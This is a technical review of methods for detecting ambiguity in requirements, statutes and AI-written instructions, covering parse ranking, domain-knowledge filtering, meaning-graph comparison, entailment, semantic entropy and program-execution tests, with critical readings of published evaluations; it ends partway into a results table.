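The evaluation used 126 sentences. The main 100 come from the test set of AmbiGO, a tool that Khezri built for a master's thesis in 2017. AmbiGO looks for fixed patterns of word types, then compares how many Google hits each reading gets. Its test set consists of phrases, so Osama and colleagues wrote a sentence around each one. SBADR's results on these sentences were:

| Type | Correct flags | False alarms | Correct passes | Misses | Precision | Recall |
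|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 23 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 96% |
| Attachment | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 53% | 100% |
| Compound nouns | 26 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 54% | 100% |
| All 100 | 59 | 34 | 6 | 1 | 63% | 98% |

Osama and colleagues report 65% precision and 99% recall, averaged over the three types. Pooling the sentences gives almost the same figures, but SBADR flagged 93 of the 100 sentences. 60 of the 100 count as ambiguous, so a program that flagged every sentence would have had 60% precision and 100% recall.

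Osama and colleagues argue that SBADR's precision at spotting ambiguous sentences is higher than the table suggests, because they count a false positive whenever it produces more readings than a sentence should have. Some of the 34 false positives may therefore be ambiguous sentences for which SBADR listed too many readings.

Some of SBADR's 34 false alarms may in fact be ambiguous sentences, but that wouldn't make the tool much more useful, because each one would also raise the precision of flagging every sentence. If none of the 34 is ambiguous, SBADR's precision is 63%, compared with 60% for flagging everything. If all of them are, the figures are 100% and 94%. SBADR's advantage is therefore between three and six percentage points, and an analyst who trusted it would still skip only seven sentences.

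The analyst would also have many bracketed parses to read. SBADR produced 399 readings for the 100 sentences, and Osama and colleagues judged 220 of them valid. The share of valid readings fell as the number per sentence rose, so the researchers suggest showing only the top two. For the telescope sentence, that would hide three of the five parses that SBADR keeps.

Precision would probably be lower in an ordinary document, where fewer sentences are ambiguous. SBADR flagged 34 of the 40 unambiguous test sentences, or 85%. At that rate, a specification with 20 ambiguous sentences out of 200 would produce about 153 false alarms and a precision of 11%. This estimate is likely too low, because every test sentence had a structure prone to ambiguity and many real sentences don't. Osama and colleagues expect technical terms to make real requirements easier for the parser, but their evaluation doesn't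 test this.

The other 26 sentences are harder examples, such as "I fed her cat food", taken mostly from language websites. SBADR flagged 23 of the 25 ambiguous ones and did not flag the only unambiguous one. Its perfect precision here means little, since only one sentence could have produced a false positive. Osama and colleagues traced both misses to the parser.

AmbiGO has the opposite problem. It flags very few phrases, whereas the other tool flags nearly everything. Osama and colleagues, who built one of the two tools, compared them after changing labels they considered wrong. For example, Khezri had marked "public utility companies" as unambiguous, but it could mean companies that run public utilities or utility companies that are public. On the new labels, AmbiGO found 13% of the ambiguous coordinations, 10% of the attachments and 22% of the compound nouns. Its precision on the first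 two types was 100%, but this is based on only about three coordinations and one attachment.

### Adding knowledge of the subject

Osama and colleagues blame many of SBADR's errors on its lack of semantic analysis. A parse can be grammatical and still make no sense, and a program needs some knowledge of the subject matter to rule out such a parse.

Statutes suit this approach because they use a restricted vocabulary. Zeller (2018), in *Detecting ambiguity in statutory texts*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, built a program that finds attachment, coordination and quantifier-scope ambiguities and then filters them. The filter uses information about the kinds of phrase a verb normally takes, the words that usually accompany common legal expressions, and a legal ontology, a structured list of legal concepts and the relations between them. For instance, in "The applicant may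 lodge an appeal with the court", "with the court" could grammatically describe the appeal. A program can drop that reading if it has the information that people lodge appeals with courts.

Zeller tested the filter and the effect of the added knowledge on the Dublin III Regulation, the EU law that determines which member state must examine an asylum application. One regulation is a narrow test, because an ontology that covers asylum procedure well may contain little that helps with a tax code, and someone has to write the missing parts.

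Ezzini, Abualhaija and colleagues (2021), in *Using Domain-specific Corpora for Improved Handling of Ambiguity in Requirements*, avoid that work with a program, MAANA, that collects the knowledge automatically. MAANA extracts the most frequent technical terms from a requirements document and looks for Wikipedia articles with matching titles. It then adds the other articles in the same categories, their subcategories and directly linked categories, except categories that are too large. For a document that mentions "satellite-based navigation", it would collect the article on satellite navigation and related articles. MAANA counts how often words occur together in this collection, much as Chantree did with the British National Corpus.

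These counts contribute to a vote on each doubtful phrase. The vote combines six clues for coordination and four for attachment, and only one clue in each group comes from the parser. Ezzini and colleagues illustrate the coordination vote with a requirement to measure "the outage of LEO (low-earth orbit) satellites and terminals". The correct reading applies "LEO" only to the satellites.

| Clue | Result for "LEO satellites and terminals" |
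|---|---|
| How often "satellites" and "terminals" occur joined by "and" or "or" | Both nouns |
| Whether "LEO" occurs more often with "satellites" than with "terminals" | Satellites only |
| Whether the two nouns appear in similar contexts | No vote |
| Whether the two nouns have similar meanings in a dictionary database | Both nouns |
| Whether the two nouns share an ending | No vote |
| The parser's top parse | Both nouns |

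A simple majority gives the wrong answer, by three votes to one. MAANA gets the right answer only by weighting the votes, with weights that Ezzini and colleagues tuned on a separate part of their data. The parser isn't always wrong. In "categorize outages with discrete tags", the tags belong with "categorize". The parser apparently chose that reading, though both frequency clues pointed to "outages".

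MAANA flags a phrase if the clues don't determine a single reading. It also flags a phrase that matches any of a set of grammatical patterns prone to ambiguity, 29 for coordination and 10 for attachment. Ezzini and colleagues tested which selection of these patterns worked best.

The evaluation of MAANA used 20 industrial documents from seven fields, containing 5,156 requirements. Two annotators with a background in linguistics spent about 295 hours labelling 2,980 phrases. A phrase counted as ambiguous if either annotator called it ambiguous or if they confidently chose different readings. By that definition, 57% of the phrases were ambiguous.

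MAANA detected ambiguity with about 80% precision and 89% recall. About 85% of the readings it offered were correct. Compared with baselines that used general-purpose text, it was about 33% better at detecting ambiguity and 16% better at interpretation.

Flagging every phrase would have given a precision of 57%. MAANA's precision was 23 points higher, while SBADR beat the same kind of baseline by three to six points on its own test. For every 100 phrases like these, MAANA would flag about 63 and miss about six ambiguous ones, and the analyst could safely skip the other 31. The tests used different sentences and definitions of ambiguity, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, MAANA would save the analyst about a third of the checking, and SBADR's published results don't show a similar benefit.

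The labels are the weak point of this evaluation. In 62% of the ambiguous cases, neither annotator noticed a problem, but they chose different readings. Ezzini and colleagues take this as evidence that unacknowledged ambiguity is common, and they report that MAANA caught about 90% of these cases. But two annotators are too few to distinguish a sentence that divides readers from one that a single person misread. One annotator had completed an internship in requirements engineering and the other had a degree in IT quality management, so neither was necessarily familiar with satellites or cars. An annotator who didn't know that terminals stay on the ground might well apply "LEO" to both nouns, while satellite engineers wouldn't disagree about the reading.

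### Newer parsers and language models

A parser trained mostly on news articles has had few requirements or statutes to learn from. Ezzini and colleagues argue that this is why general-purpose parsers handle coordination and attachment poorly in specialised documents. In *Legal-CGEL*, Waldon, Wells and colleagues describe a treebank of legal English that they are building, beginning with US statutes. Developers could use it to train a parser on statutes, or at least to measure how often a parser gets them wrong. However, a treebank usually records only one tree for each sentence, so a parser trained to reproduce that tree may become more accurate without getting better at recognising when a second reading is reasonable.

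Replacing the Stanford parser in SBADR with a neural one would also require a new margin for the fourth filter, preferably one based on how human readers split between the possible readings. Many neural parsers learn only to score the correct tree above the others by some amount, so their scores aren't logarithms of probabilities, and a gap of 0.21 between two of them can't be converted to odds.

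A language model can rank the readings instead, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. A program could write out each reading as an unambiguous sentence and compare the sentences' probabilities. For the weather requirement, the sentences might be "The product shall show a forecast for the next 24 hours" and "The product shall keep showing the weather for 24 hours". But the comparison also favors familiar wording and short sentences. The forecast reading might score higher because people often write about forecasts, even if the customer wanted the day-long display.

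### What parse trees leave out

Parse ranking can detect a second reading only if that reading has a different parse tree. "The alarm is turned off" has the same tree whether it means that the noise stops or that the alarm no longer works. "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze" also has the same tree whether "they" refers to the trucks or the roads. Osama and colleagues limit SBADR to ambiguities of grammatical structure and say that ambiguities of reference need a deeper analysis of meaning and context.

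The parse tree doesn't show missing information either. "The server shall send a notice within 60 seconds of a failed backup" can have a good parse even though it names no recipient, and the tree for "Generate a dial tone" doesn't show which country's standard applies. SBADR also analyses each sentence separately, so it can't use a definition in the previous paragraph to rule out a reading or reveal a new one.

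Two different parse trees can have the same meaning. The University of Pennsylvania's *Syntactic ambiguity in the courts* compares this to arithmetic, where (1 + 2) + 3 and 1 + (2 + 3) have the same total. A single tree can also leave the meaning open. In SBADR's telescope example, the top parse attaches "on the hill" to "saw", which doesn't settle whether the speaker or the boy was on the hill.

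## Semantic divergence: asking whether the readings differ in effect

In the University of Pennsylvania course notes, the linguist Mark Liberman contrasts 1 + 2 + 3, where moving the brackets doesn't change the result, with (1 + 2) × 3, which is 9, and 1 + (2 × 3), which is 7.

The grouping of words in English phrases also matters only sometimes. "Grated Parmesan cheese" can mean Parmesan cheese that has been grated or cheese of the "grated Parmesan" kind, and a shopper gets the same product either way. But in "100% grated Parmesan cheese", "100%" can apply to the whole phrase, in which case the product is pure cheese, or only to "grated", in which case it is fully grated but could contain other ingredients.

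Shoppers sued over a product that carried this label but contained 8.8% cellulose from wood pulp. A court at first accepted the label, and Liberman says this was partly because the wood pulp was also 100% grated. A federal appeals court revived the litigation in 2020, reasoning that ordinary shoppers could take the label to mean that the product was pure cheese.

Both phrases have two parse trees, so parse ranking could flag either one. To flag only "100% grated Parmesan cheese", a detector needs to measure how plausible each reading is and how far apart the readings are in meaning or effect.

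### Plausibility times distance

A simple way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × d

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a reader adopts each reading, and d is the distance between the readings, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different). The probabilities can come from parser scores, a reader panel's votes or a language model's samples. Two independent readers choose different readings with probability 2p₁p₂, so the score is half the average distance between their readings.

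| Text | p₁ | p₂ | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grated Parmesan cheese | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds. | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours. | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.25 |

The weather probabilities come from SBADR's parser scores, and the other figures are illustrative. The cheese phrase scores zero because its readings don't differ in effect. The accident sentence scores close to zero because hardly anyone would take it to mean that the same person is in every accident. The weather requirement scores almost 0.25, the highest possible score for two readings. If a sentence has three or more readings, a program can add up the products for every pair.

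Capping the distance at 1 can give a rare but dangerous reading a low score. Suppose 5% of engineers take "the alarm is turned off" to mean that the device can no longer raise an alarm. The score is at most 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, a fifth of the weather requirement's, even though a disabled alarm could kill people. A safety-critical project could remove the cap and measure distance by the harm a misunderstanding would cause.

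### Comparing meaning graphs

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as "show" and "weather", and labelled edges mark the role each plays, such as who does the showing and what they show. AMR leaves out word order and most grammatical detail, so two differently worded sentences with the same meaning should have the same graph.

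The usual way to compare two AMR graphs is Smatch, a score from 0 to 1. A program breaks each graph into small facts, such as "this node is weather" or "weather is the thing shown", and pairs nodes in one graph with nodes in the other so that as many facts as possible match. Smatch combines the precision and recall of those matches into an F1 score. If the graphs contain the same number of facts, the score is the share of facts that match.

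A simplified graph of the weather requirement has four nodes ("product", "show", "weather" and "next 24 hours") and three edges, or seven facts in total. The readings differ only in whether "next 24 hours" connects to "weather" or to "show". Six of the seven facts match, so Smatch is 0.86 and the distance is only 0.14, although the readings describe different products. An unrelated clause would add more matching facts and make the distance even smaller. Checking only whether the graphs are identical is safer.

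Wein, Wang and Schneider (2022), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Semantic Equivalence with Abstract Meaning Representation*, applied this strict test to translations. They drew graphs by hand for 100 pairs of English and French sentences that crowdworkers had already compared. The crowdworkers had found no difference in meaning in 43 pairs, but the graphs matched in only 17 of them. In the English sentence of one of the other 26 pairs, a song reaches number one "within a few weeks" of its release; in the French, it does so in the first week. A reader might ignore that difference in an article about a band, but it would matter if the sentence set a contract deadline. A program that compared the hand-drawn graphs recognised 14 of the 17 matching pairs and accepted no others.

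Results are less reliable when a program also draws the graphs. On the same English sentences, the automatic graphs had a Smatch score of only 0.52 against the hand-drawn ones. Wein and colleagues could still use automatic graphs to pick out sentences with nearly the same meaning. In a separate test on 301 Spanish-English pairs, those with a graph similarity above 0.7 had an average human rating of 4.86 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for pairs above 0.7 on BERTScore, a measure based on a language model's internal representations. But across the whole range, BERTScore matched the human ratings slightly more closely. Automatic graphs may therefore be more useful for discarding rival readings with the same meaning than for ranking how much the others differ.

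Legal text is even harder to parse. *An empirical evaluation of AMR parsing for legal documents* (Vu and Nguyen, 2018) tested five AMR parsers on 128 sentences from an English version of the Japanese Civil Code, and their Smatch scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.48. Long sentences explain only part of this. The code's sentences averaged 31 words, but the parser that scored 0.48 on them scored 0.60 on general English sentences of 31 to 40 words.

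Some of the errors would reverse a rule or remove it. One parser dropped the negation from "No abuse of rights is permitted". In another example, only one of the five parsers kept the concept of obligation. Newer parsers may do better, but a parser that gets half the facts wrong can't reliably detect a difference of one fact in seven.

A parser normally returns one graph for a sentence, so someone first has to write out each reading as a separate sentence. Standard AMR also doesn't record quantifier scope, so "All sections have a hallway" has the same graph whether or not the sections share a hallway.

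### Testing what each reading entails

Two readings also differ if different conclusions follow from them. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled neutral. For the weather requirement, a useful hypothesis would be "The product displays tomorrow morning's expected temperature," which follows from the forecast reading but not from the day-long display reading.

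Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, used this idea to build AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English sentence pairs. About 35% of the pairs have more than one correct label, and each label comes with a rewording that makes its reading explicit. One pair has the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis that they are not a couple. The label is contradiction if the premise means they are married to each other, and neutral if it means only that each is married, possibly to someone else.

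An annotator can label such a pair without listing every reading of the premise. That list can be very long. In a treebank that Liu and colleagues cite, 5% of the sentences have at least 650,000 possible semantic analyses. But each hypothesis tests only one consequence, so readings that differ in some other way receive the same label.

AmbiEnt also shows that crowdworkers disagreed about ambiguous pairs mostly because they adopted different readings, rather than because they disagreed about what followed from a reading. When nine crowdworkers labelled each pair, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. Kappa rose to 0.67 after the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with a rewording that expressed only one reading.

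Liu and colleagues then tested language models in three ways. One test uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A model writes 100 continuations of the reworded sentence, which has only one reading. The researchers then compare the probabilities it assigns to each continuation *c* after the reworded sentence and after the ambiguous one:

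KL divergence ≈ average of [log P(c | reworded) − log P(c | ambiguous)]

A small value means that the model already gives such continuations a high probability after the ambiguous sentence. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun in the ambiguous sentence, for instance "school" with "library". The model passes if every true reading is closer to the ambiguous sentence than the control is. Google's FLAN-T5 passed on 81% of the examples, and three other models passed on 69% to 76%. Guessing would pass on 33%. This test depends on wording as well as meaning, because a formal rewording may lead to formal continuations.

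The other tests asked models about readings directly. Crowdworkers accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts to write out the readings and match them to labels, compared with 90% for AmbiEnt's own readings and labels. GPT-4 was right on 63% of true-or-false questions about what a sentence could mean, where guessing would score 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it gave contradictory answers, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

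These results are from 2023 and don't show what current models can do. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) also uses AmbiEnt, but to test ShaQ, a method that estimates how much of a model's uncertainty comes from each part of its input. The sum of these shares was consistently higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones, and it separated the two groups better than the rival methods did.

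Entailment models can also help find ambiguity in unannotated text. Liu and colleagues had a model paraphrase each of 200 political claims five times. They then used a second model to check whether the claim entailed each paraphrase, and flagged the claim if this second model predicted more than one label. One flagged claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must wait for parole, which could mean the shortest wait or the longest.

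The method found 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but its precision was only 12.4%. Those percentages fit 16 correct flags out of 129, or 24 out of 193. Either way, it flagged most of the claims, and flagging all of them would have given a similar precision (9% or 13.5%). Its true precision is probably higher, because many of the false alarms were ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

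Semantic entropy applies entailment to a model's answers instead of to the original sentence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023 as a measure of a model's uncertainty. A program samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) log₂ p(group)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what the weather product should display, and each answer uses different words. Treating them as ten separate answers gives an entropy of 3.3 bits. But if six mean a forecast and four mean the current weather, grouping them by meaning leaves two groups, and the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

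### Running the readings as programs

If the answers are programs, a computer can group them by running them. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks requirements this way before it writes the final code.

ClarifyGPT asks a language model for a few test inputs, including unusual ones, and makes many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or deleting part of a string. It samples several programs from the same requirement and runs them all on these inputs. If their outputs are identical, it treats the requirement as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output and gives the model one program from each group. The model compares them and writes questions for the user. ClarifyGPT then adds the questions and answers to the requirement and generates the final program.

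The weather requirement shows how this works. Suppose a model writes 20 programs, and each prints a list of weather conditions. Thirteen print the forecast for the next 24 hours. The other seven print the current weather until 24 hours have passed and then go blank. Three test inputs might give these outputs:

| Test input | 13 forecast programs | 7 day-long displays | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
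| Hour 1, sunny now and all day | Sun | Sun | Yes |
| Hour 1, sunny now, rain later | Sun, rain | Sun | No |
| Hour 25, sunny now and all day | Sun | Blank | No |

The programs fall into two groups, so ClarifyGPT would ask the user which behaviour they want. The semantic entropy is 0.93 bits. The test also gives a natural measure of the distance between the groups, the share of inputs on which they differ. Here that share is two out of three, so the combined score is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.67, or about 0.15.

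This method detects ambiguity only if the test inputs include cases where the readings differ. If the only test had been the sunny day at hour 1, all 20 programs would have formed one group and the requirement would have passed as clear. The two readings of the air-defence requirement differ only for friendly aircraft, so tests without friendly aircraft would miss that ambiguity too. A distance based on the share of inputs where programs differ also depends on how often the tests include such cases. The same applies to reward functions, which a researcher can compare by scoring the same behaviour with each.

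Running programs also reveals faults other than ambiguity. Mu and colleagues give the example "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. The request is underspecified rather than ambiguous, but the programs would still split into groups by their output, and the user would still need to answer a question.

Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. The system flagged 140 of them, about a third, as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with programming experience answered the questions. Pass@1, the share of problems for which the program passed every test, rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every requirement, reached 73.8%.

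Part of that gain may come from the tests rather than from resolving ambiguity. The participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, so their answers could reveal to the model what the tests required even when the wording was clear. In a larger experiment, a language model that could see the tests played the user, and GPT-4's average over four sets of problems rose from 68.0% to 75.8%. Neither experiment included human judgments of whether the flagged requirements were ambiguous.

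Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, present SpecFix, a program that rewrites requirements without asking anyone. It relies on sample inputs and outputs that the requirement already contains:

1. **Sample.** SpecFix has a model write 20 programs and groups them by output. It calculates the semantic entropy and the "example consistency", the average share of the examples that the programs get right.
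2. **Check.** If the entropy is 0 and the example consistency is 1, SpecFix leaves the requirement alone.
3. **Choose a target.** If any group gets every example right, SpecFix picks the largest such group. Otherwise it takes a program from the largest group and has the model correct it to match the examples.
4. **Reword.** The model receives the target program and the rejected ones and makes a small change to the requirement so that it fits only the target.
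5. **Repeat.** SpecFix samples programs from the new wording and keeps it if the entropy falls and the consistency rises. It makes up to three attempts.

One requirement asked for a function to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every copy of any connection that appears more than once, or keeping only the first copy. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy, so the entropy was zero and ClarifyGPT would have passed the requirement as clear. But the example showed that the user wanted every copy deleted. After SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", the model wrote the correct program.

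Step 5, as Jia and colleagues published it, would reject this repair because it requires the entropy to fall, and the entropy was already zero. The version that produced the results must have used a looser rule.

SpecFix changed about 24% of the requirements in two sets of Python problems. Averaged over three models and both sets, Pass@1 on the changed requirements rose from 46% to 61%. Across all the requirements, the gain was 4.3 percentage points. Asking GPT-4o directly to judge which requirements were ambiguous and rewrite them worked much worse. It changed 83% of one set, and Pass@1 on that set fell from 78% to 76%.

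Most of SpecFix's benefit seems to come from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on one set of problems, reducing only the entropy improved Pass@1 by 0.9%, matching only the examples improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. Disagreement between programs can show that a requirement needs attention, but not which group of programs the user wants. Many specifications contain no examples that would settle the question.

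### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Sampled answers can differ because the text is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know how to do the task. If a model guesses at the formula for the surface area of a pyramid, its programs will give different outputs even if the requirement is clear. ClarifyGPT's rule is especially vulnerable to this because one faulty program is enough for it to flag the requirement. A unanimity threshold for human judges has the same weakness.

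SpecFix's results suggest that it fixes many misunderstandings specific to one model. When the model that helped reword a requirement also wrote the new programs, Pass@1 rose by an average of 15 percentage points. When a different model wrote them, the average gain was about 5 points, and the score fell in three of the twelve comparisons. The other models should have benefited more if the wording had been the whole problem. They still benefited on average, so some of the changes probably removed real ambiguity.

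Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from the input or the task, and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. "Who is the president of this country?" has high aleatoric uncertainty because the reader can't tell which country is meant. "What is 2 + 3?" has none, so any uncertainty about the answer is epistemic.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by adding clarifications to the input. A language model generates several, such as "This country refers to the US", and a model answers each clarified version several times. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

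H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

X is the original input, C a clarification and Y the answer. The left term is the entropy of all the answers together. The last term is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified version. The middle term, the mutual information, is the part of the entropy that depends on which clarification the model received. Hou and colleagues use it to estimate ambiguity.

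Suppose half the programs generated for the weather requirement show a forecast and half display current conditions all day, so the total entropy is 1 bit. A researcher then writes two clarified versions of the requirement, one asking for a forecast and one for a continuous display of current conditions. If every program follows the version it was generated from, no entropy remains within either version, and the whole bit came from the ambiguity. If both versions still produce an even mix, the whole bit remains, and the problem lies with the model, provided the clarifications are clear.

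Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, some of them ambiguous, and on AmbigInst, a set of instructions they generated with ChatGPT. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous input scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
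| Asking the model how confident it is that the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Clarifications written by a model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Reference clarifications from the data set | 89.8% | 96.7% |

On AmbigQA, semantic entropy was barely better than guessing. Adding clarifications helped a great deal, and reference clarifications helped even more. This suggests that the hardest part is finding the possible readings. A model that doesn't generate the day-long display as a reading can't write a clarification for it, so the method would miss the ambiguity.

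*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) argues that a detector doesn't need the answers. Answers can hide ambiguity when a model gives the same guess for every reading, and exaggerate it when a model responds differently to two clarifications with the same meaning. Changing only the model that answered, with the clarifications kept fixed, changed the AUROC by up to 4.2 points, so the scores depended on that model as well as the text.

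Their alternative is to generate clarifications, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups. In one version, a model also estimates how likely each reading is. On three sets of ambiguous and clear questions, this version had an average AUROC of 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best answer-based method. It also generated far less text. For questions that a model has to turn into database queries, it generated about 200 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, while the answer-based methods generated between 3,900 and 5,100.

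Of the three sets, the database questions are the closest to software requirements, because their ambiguities include scope and attachment and each reading has its own executable query. The new method had its clearest advantage on this set, about 5 points on average, but its AUROC was only 61% to 64%, which is too low to trust without a person checking the results.

A method that considers only the readings, and not the answers they produce, cannot measure how far apart those answers are. Nahum and colleagues discuss the question "What is the tallest building in the world?", which could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, both readings give the same answer. An entropy over readings still counts the question as ambiguous, whereas a behavioural test gives a distance of zero. The ambiguity may matter later, for instance if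 someone asks how tall the building is.

For a specification, it makes sense to combine the approaches by using clarifications to find the readings, then generating and running programs for each reading. This would provide both the probabilities and the distance for the combined score. It would also take less computation than sampling answers for every clarification, because several clarifications often express the same reading. Nahum and colleagues suggest a similar way to save computation when also estimating the model's lack of knowledge.

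Measuring spread can also miss ambiguity when a model consistently uses one reading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions that models answered than for questions they got wrong. A user who relied on those scores would be most likely to trust the model when it had picked a reading without saying so. Some models did better when researchers asked them to state their uncertainty in words.

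*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores, even when combined, did not distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Adding a separate classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions made it easier to predict which answers were wrong, for both ambiguous and clear questions.

Using more than one model can also expose mistakes that a single model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least. Even in those cases, different models disagreed more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. So where DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 identical programs for "repeating" connections, a second model might have written a different one. But disagreement between models doesn't prove the text is ambiguous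 either, since one of them may be wrong.

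## Instructions that AI systems write and read

AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, now write instructions for one another. An orchestrator agent splits a job into parts and writes a task description for each sub-agent. These descriptions are specifications, so they can be ambiguous. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example "set the counter", where the receiving agent may choose the wrong counter or the wrong value. A person might ask which counter the sender meant, but an agent may make up the missing detail. Small errors can grow as messages pass along a chain of agents.

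The older detection methods would work on instructions that AI systems write and read if three conditions held. Parsers would have to handle long prompts full of headings, lists and code. The failures would have to come from the wording, because the detectors examine only the text. The readers who check an instruction would have to be independent of the model that wrote it. The evidence on all three is limited, and much of it comes from text that people wrote or that researchers made ambiguous on purpose.

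### Parsing lists and fragments

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a program that breaks long answers into factual claims that someone can check one by one. Before extracting claims from a sentence, Claimify has a language model look for ambiguity in it. The test used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, so a language model wrote the text that OpenAI's GPT-4o checked. The answers aren't instructions, but many of them contain the same bulleted lists and bold labels as a typical prompt.

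These lists cause problems even before parsing. Many items had no full stop, so the standard sentence splitter would have run them together. The researchers therefore split the text at line breaks first. They later excluded 8% of the resulting 6,490 sentences because they were incomplete sentences, questions, commands, references, or lines that only introduced a list.

Claimify flagged the list item "The development of hydrogen and biofuels as alternative fuels for transportation and industry." This could mean that both fuels serve both purposes, or that hydrogen is for transportation and biofuels are for industry. SBADR would probably miss this ambiguity because the item contains no verb, and SBADR throws away any parse without a verb phrase. Four of the six flagged examples that Metropolitansky and Larson print are not complete sentences.

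The meaning of a list item can also depend on the line that introduces the list. "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company has done. Claimify gives the model the five preceding sentences as context, which may not include the introductory line if the list is long.

Claimify drops a sentence if the context doesn't show which reading is right. To decide this, GPT-4o predicts whether a group of readers would probably agree on a reading, but no actual readers took part. The published counts imply that Claimify dropped roughly 1% of all sentences for this reason. Nobody has measured how many of those were ambiguous or how many ambiguous sentences it missed, and Metropolitansky and Larson leave that evaluation to future work.

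In a structured prompt, the ambiguity is often in how one line relates to another. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) had language models write particle physics programs from "task cards", which physicists write as lists of requirements under headings. One card selects jets (sprays of particles) above a certain momentum. A later line requires the program to discard any collision with "b-tagged jets", jets that probably came from a bottom quark. It is unclear whether this means only the selected jets or every jet in the collision. In one comparison, a 14-billion-parameter model's program checked only jets above the momentum limit, while a 70-billion-parameter model's program checked them all. The line has the same parse tree on both readings, so ranking its parses would not reveal the ambiguity.

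None of the studies discussed here applies parse ranking to instructions written by AI, so they provide no evidence of how accurate it would be.

### Asking a model whether a requirement is ambiguous

A language model can read lists, fragments and code, so the obvious alternative is to ask one whether a text is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested this with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 short Python tasks. Each task has a clear requirement and four ambiguous variants. One variant has a word with two senses, one has ambiguous grammar, one has a phrase with two meanings, and one leaves out a detail. (Orchid's name for the last type is vagueness, but it is closer to underspecification.) The variants came from a four-step process:

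1. **Rewrite.** DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, rewrites the clear requirement to introduce one ambiguity of the chosen type.
2. **Judge.** DeepSeek-V3 checks that the ambiguity is of the right type, would change the code and sounds natural. If not, it tries again, up to five times.
3. **Explain.** DeepSeek-V3 identifies the ambiguous words and lists the possible readings.
4. **Check by hand.** People compared 1,312 of the 5,216 variants with the originals and revised those that failed. This took more than 246 hours, or about 11 minutes per variant. The other 3,904 variants had no such check.

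In one variant, the task is to return the strings in a list that contain a given "pattern". If "pattern" means literal text, searching "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" for "a\*" finds nothing. If it means a regular expression, a notation in which "a\*" stands for any number of a's, one of the example programs returns the first three strings.

Other variants are less convincing. One reads "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." The original task asked for the product of the odd digits, so the intended answer for 3526 is 3 × 5 = 15, while multiplying all the digits gives 180. A reader of the variant would have no reason to leave out the even digits. The variant clearly specifies a different program, so a model that followed it correctly would fail the test.

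To test detection, Yang, Hu and colleagues asked five models whether each requirement was ambiguous. Precision was around 50% for every type of ambiguity. They conclude that models tend to regard most requirements as ambiguous, and the design of the test supports this. Each ambiguous variant has one clear original, so half the items for each type are ambiguous, and a model that flagged everything would have a precision of exactly 50%. Yang, Hu and colleagues don't state this split outright, but their published figures fit it.

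With an even mix, precision and recall also reveal how many clear requirements each model flagged. These are the results for words with two senses in the 164 tasks taken from HumanEval+, a standard coding benchmark:

| Model | Released | Precision | Recall | Clear requirements flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
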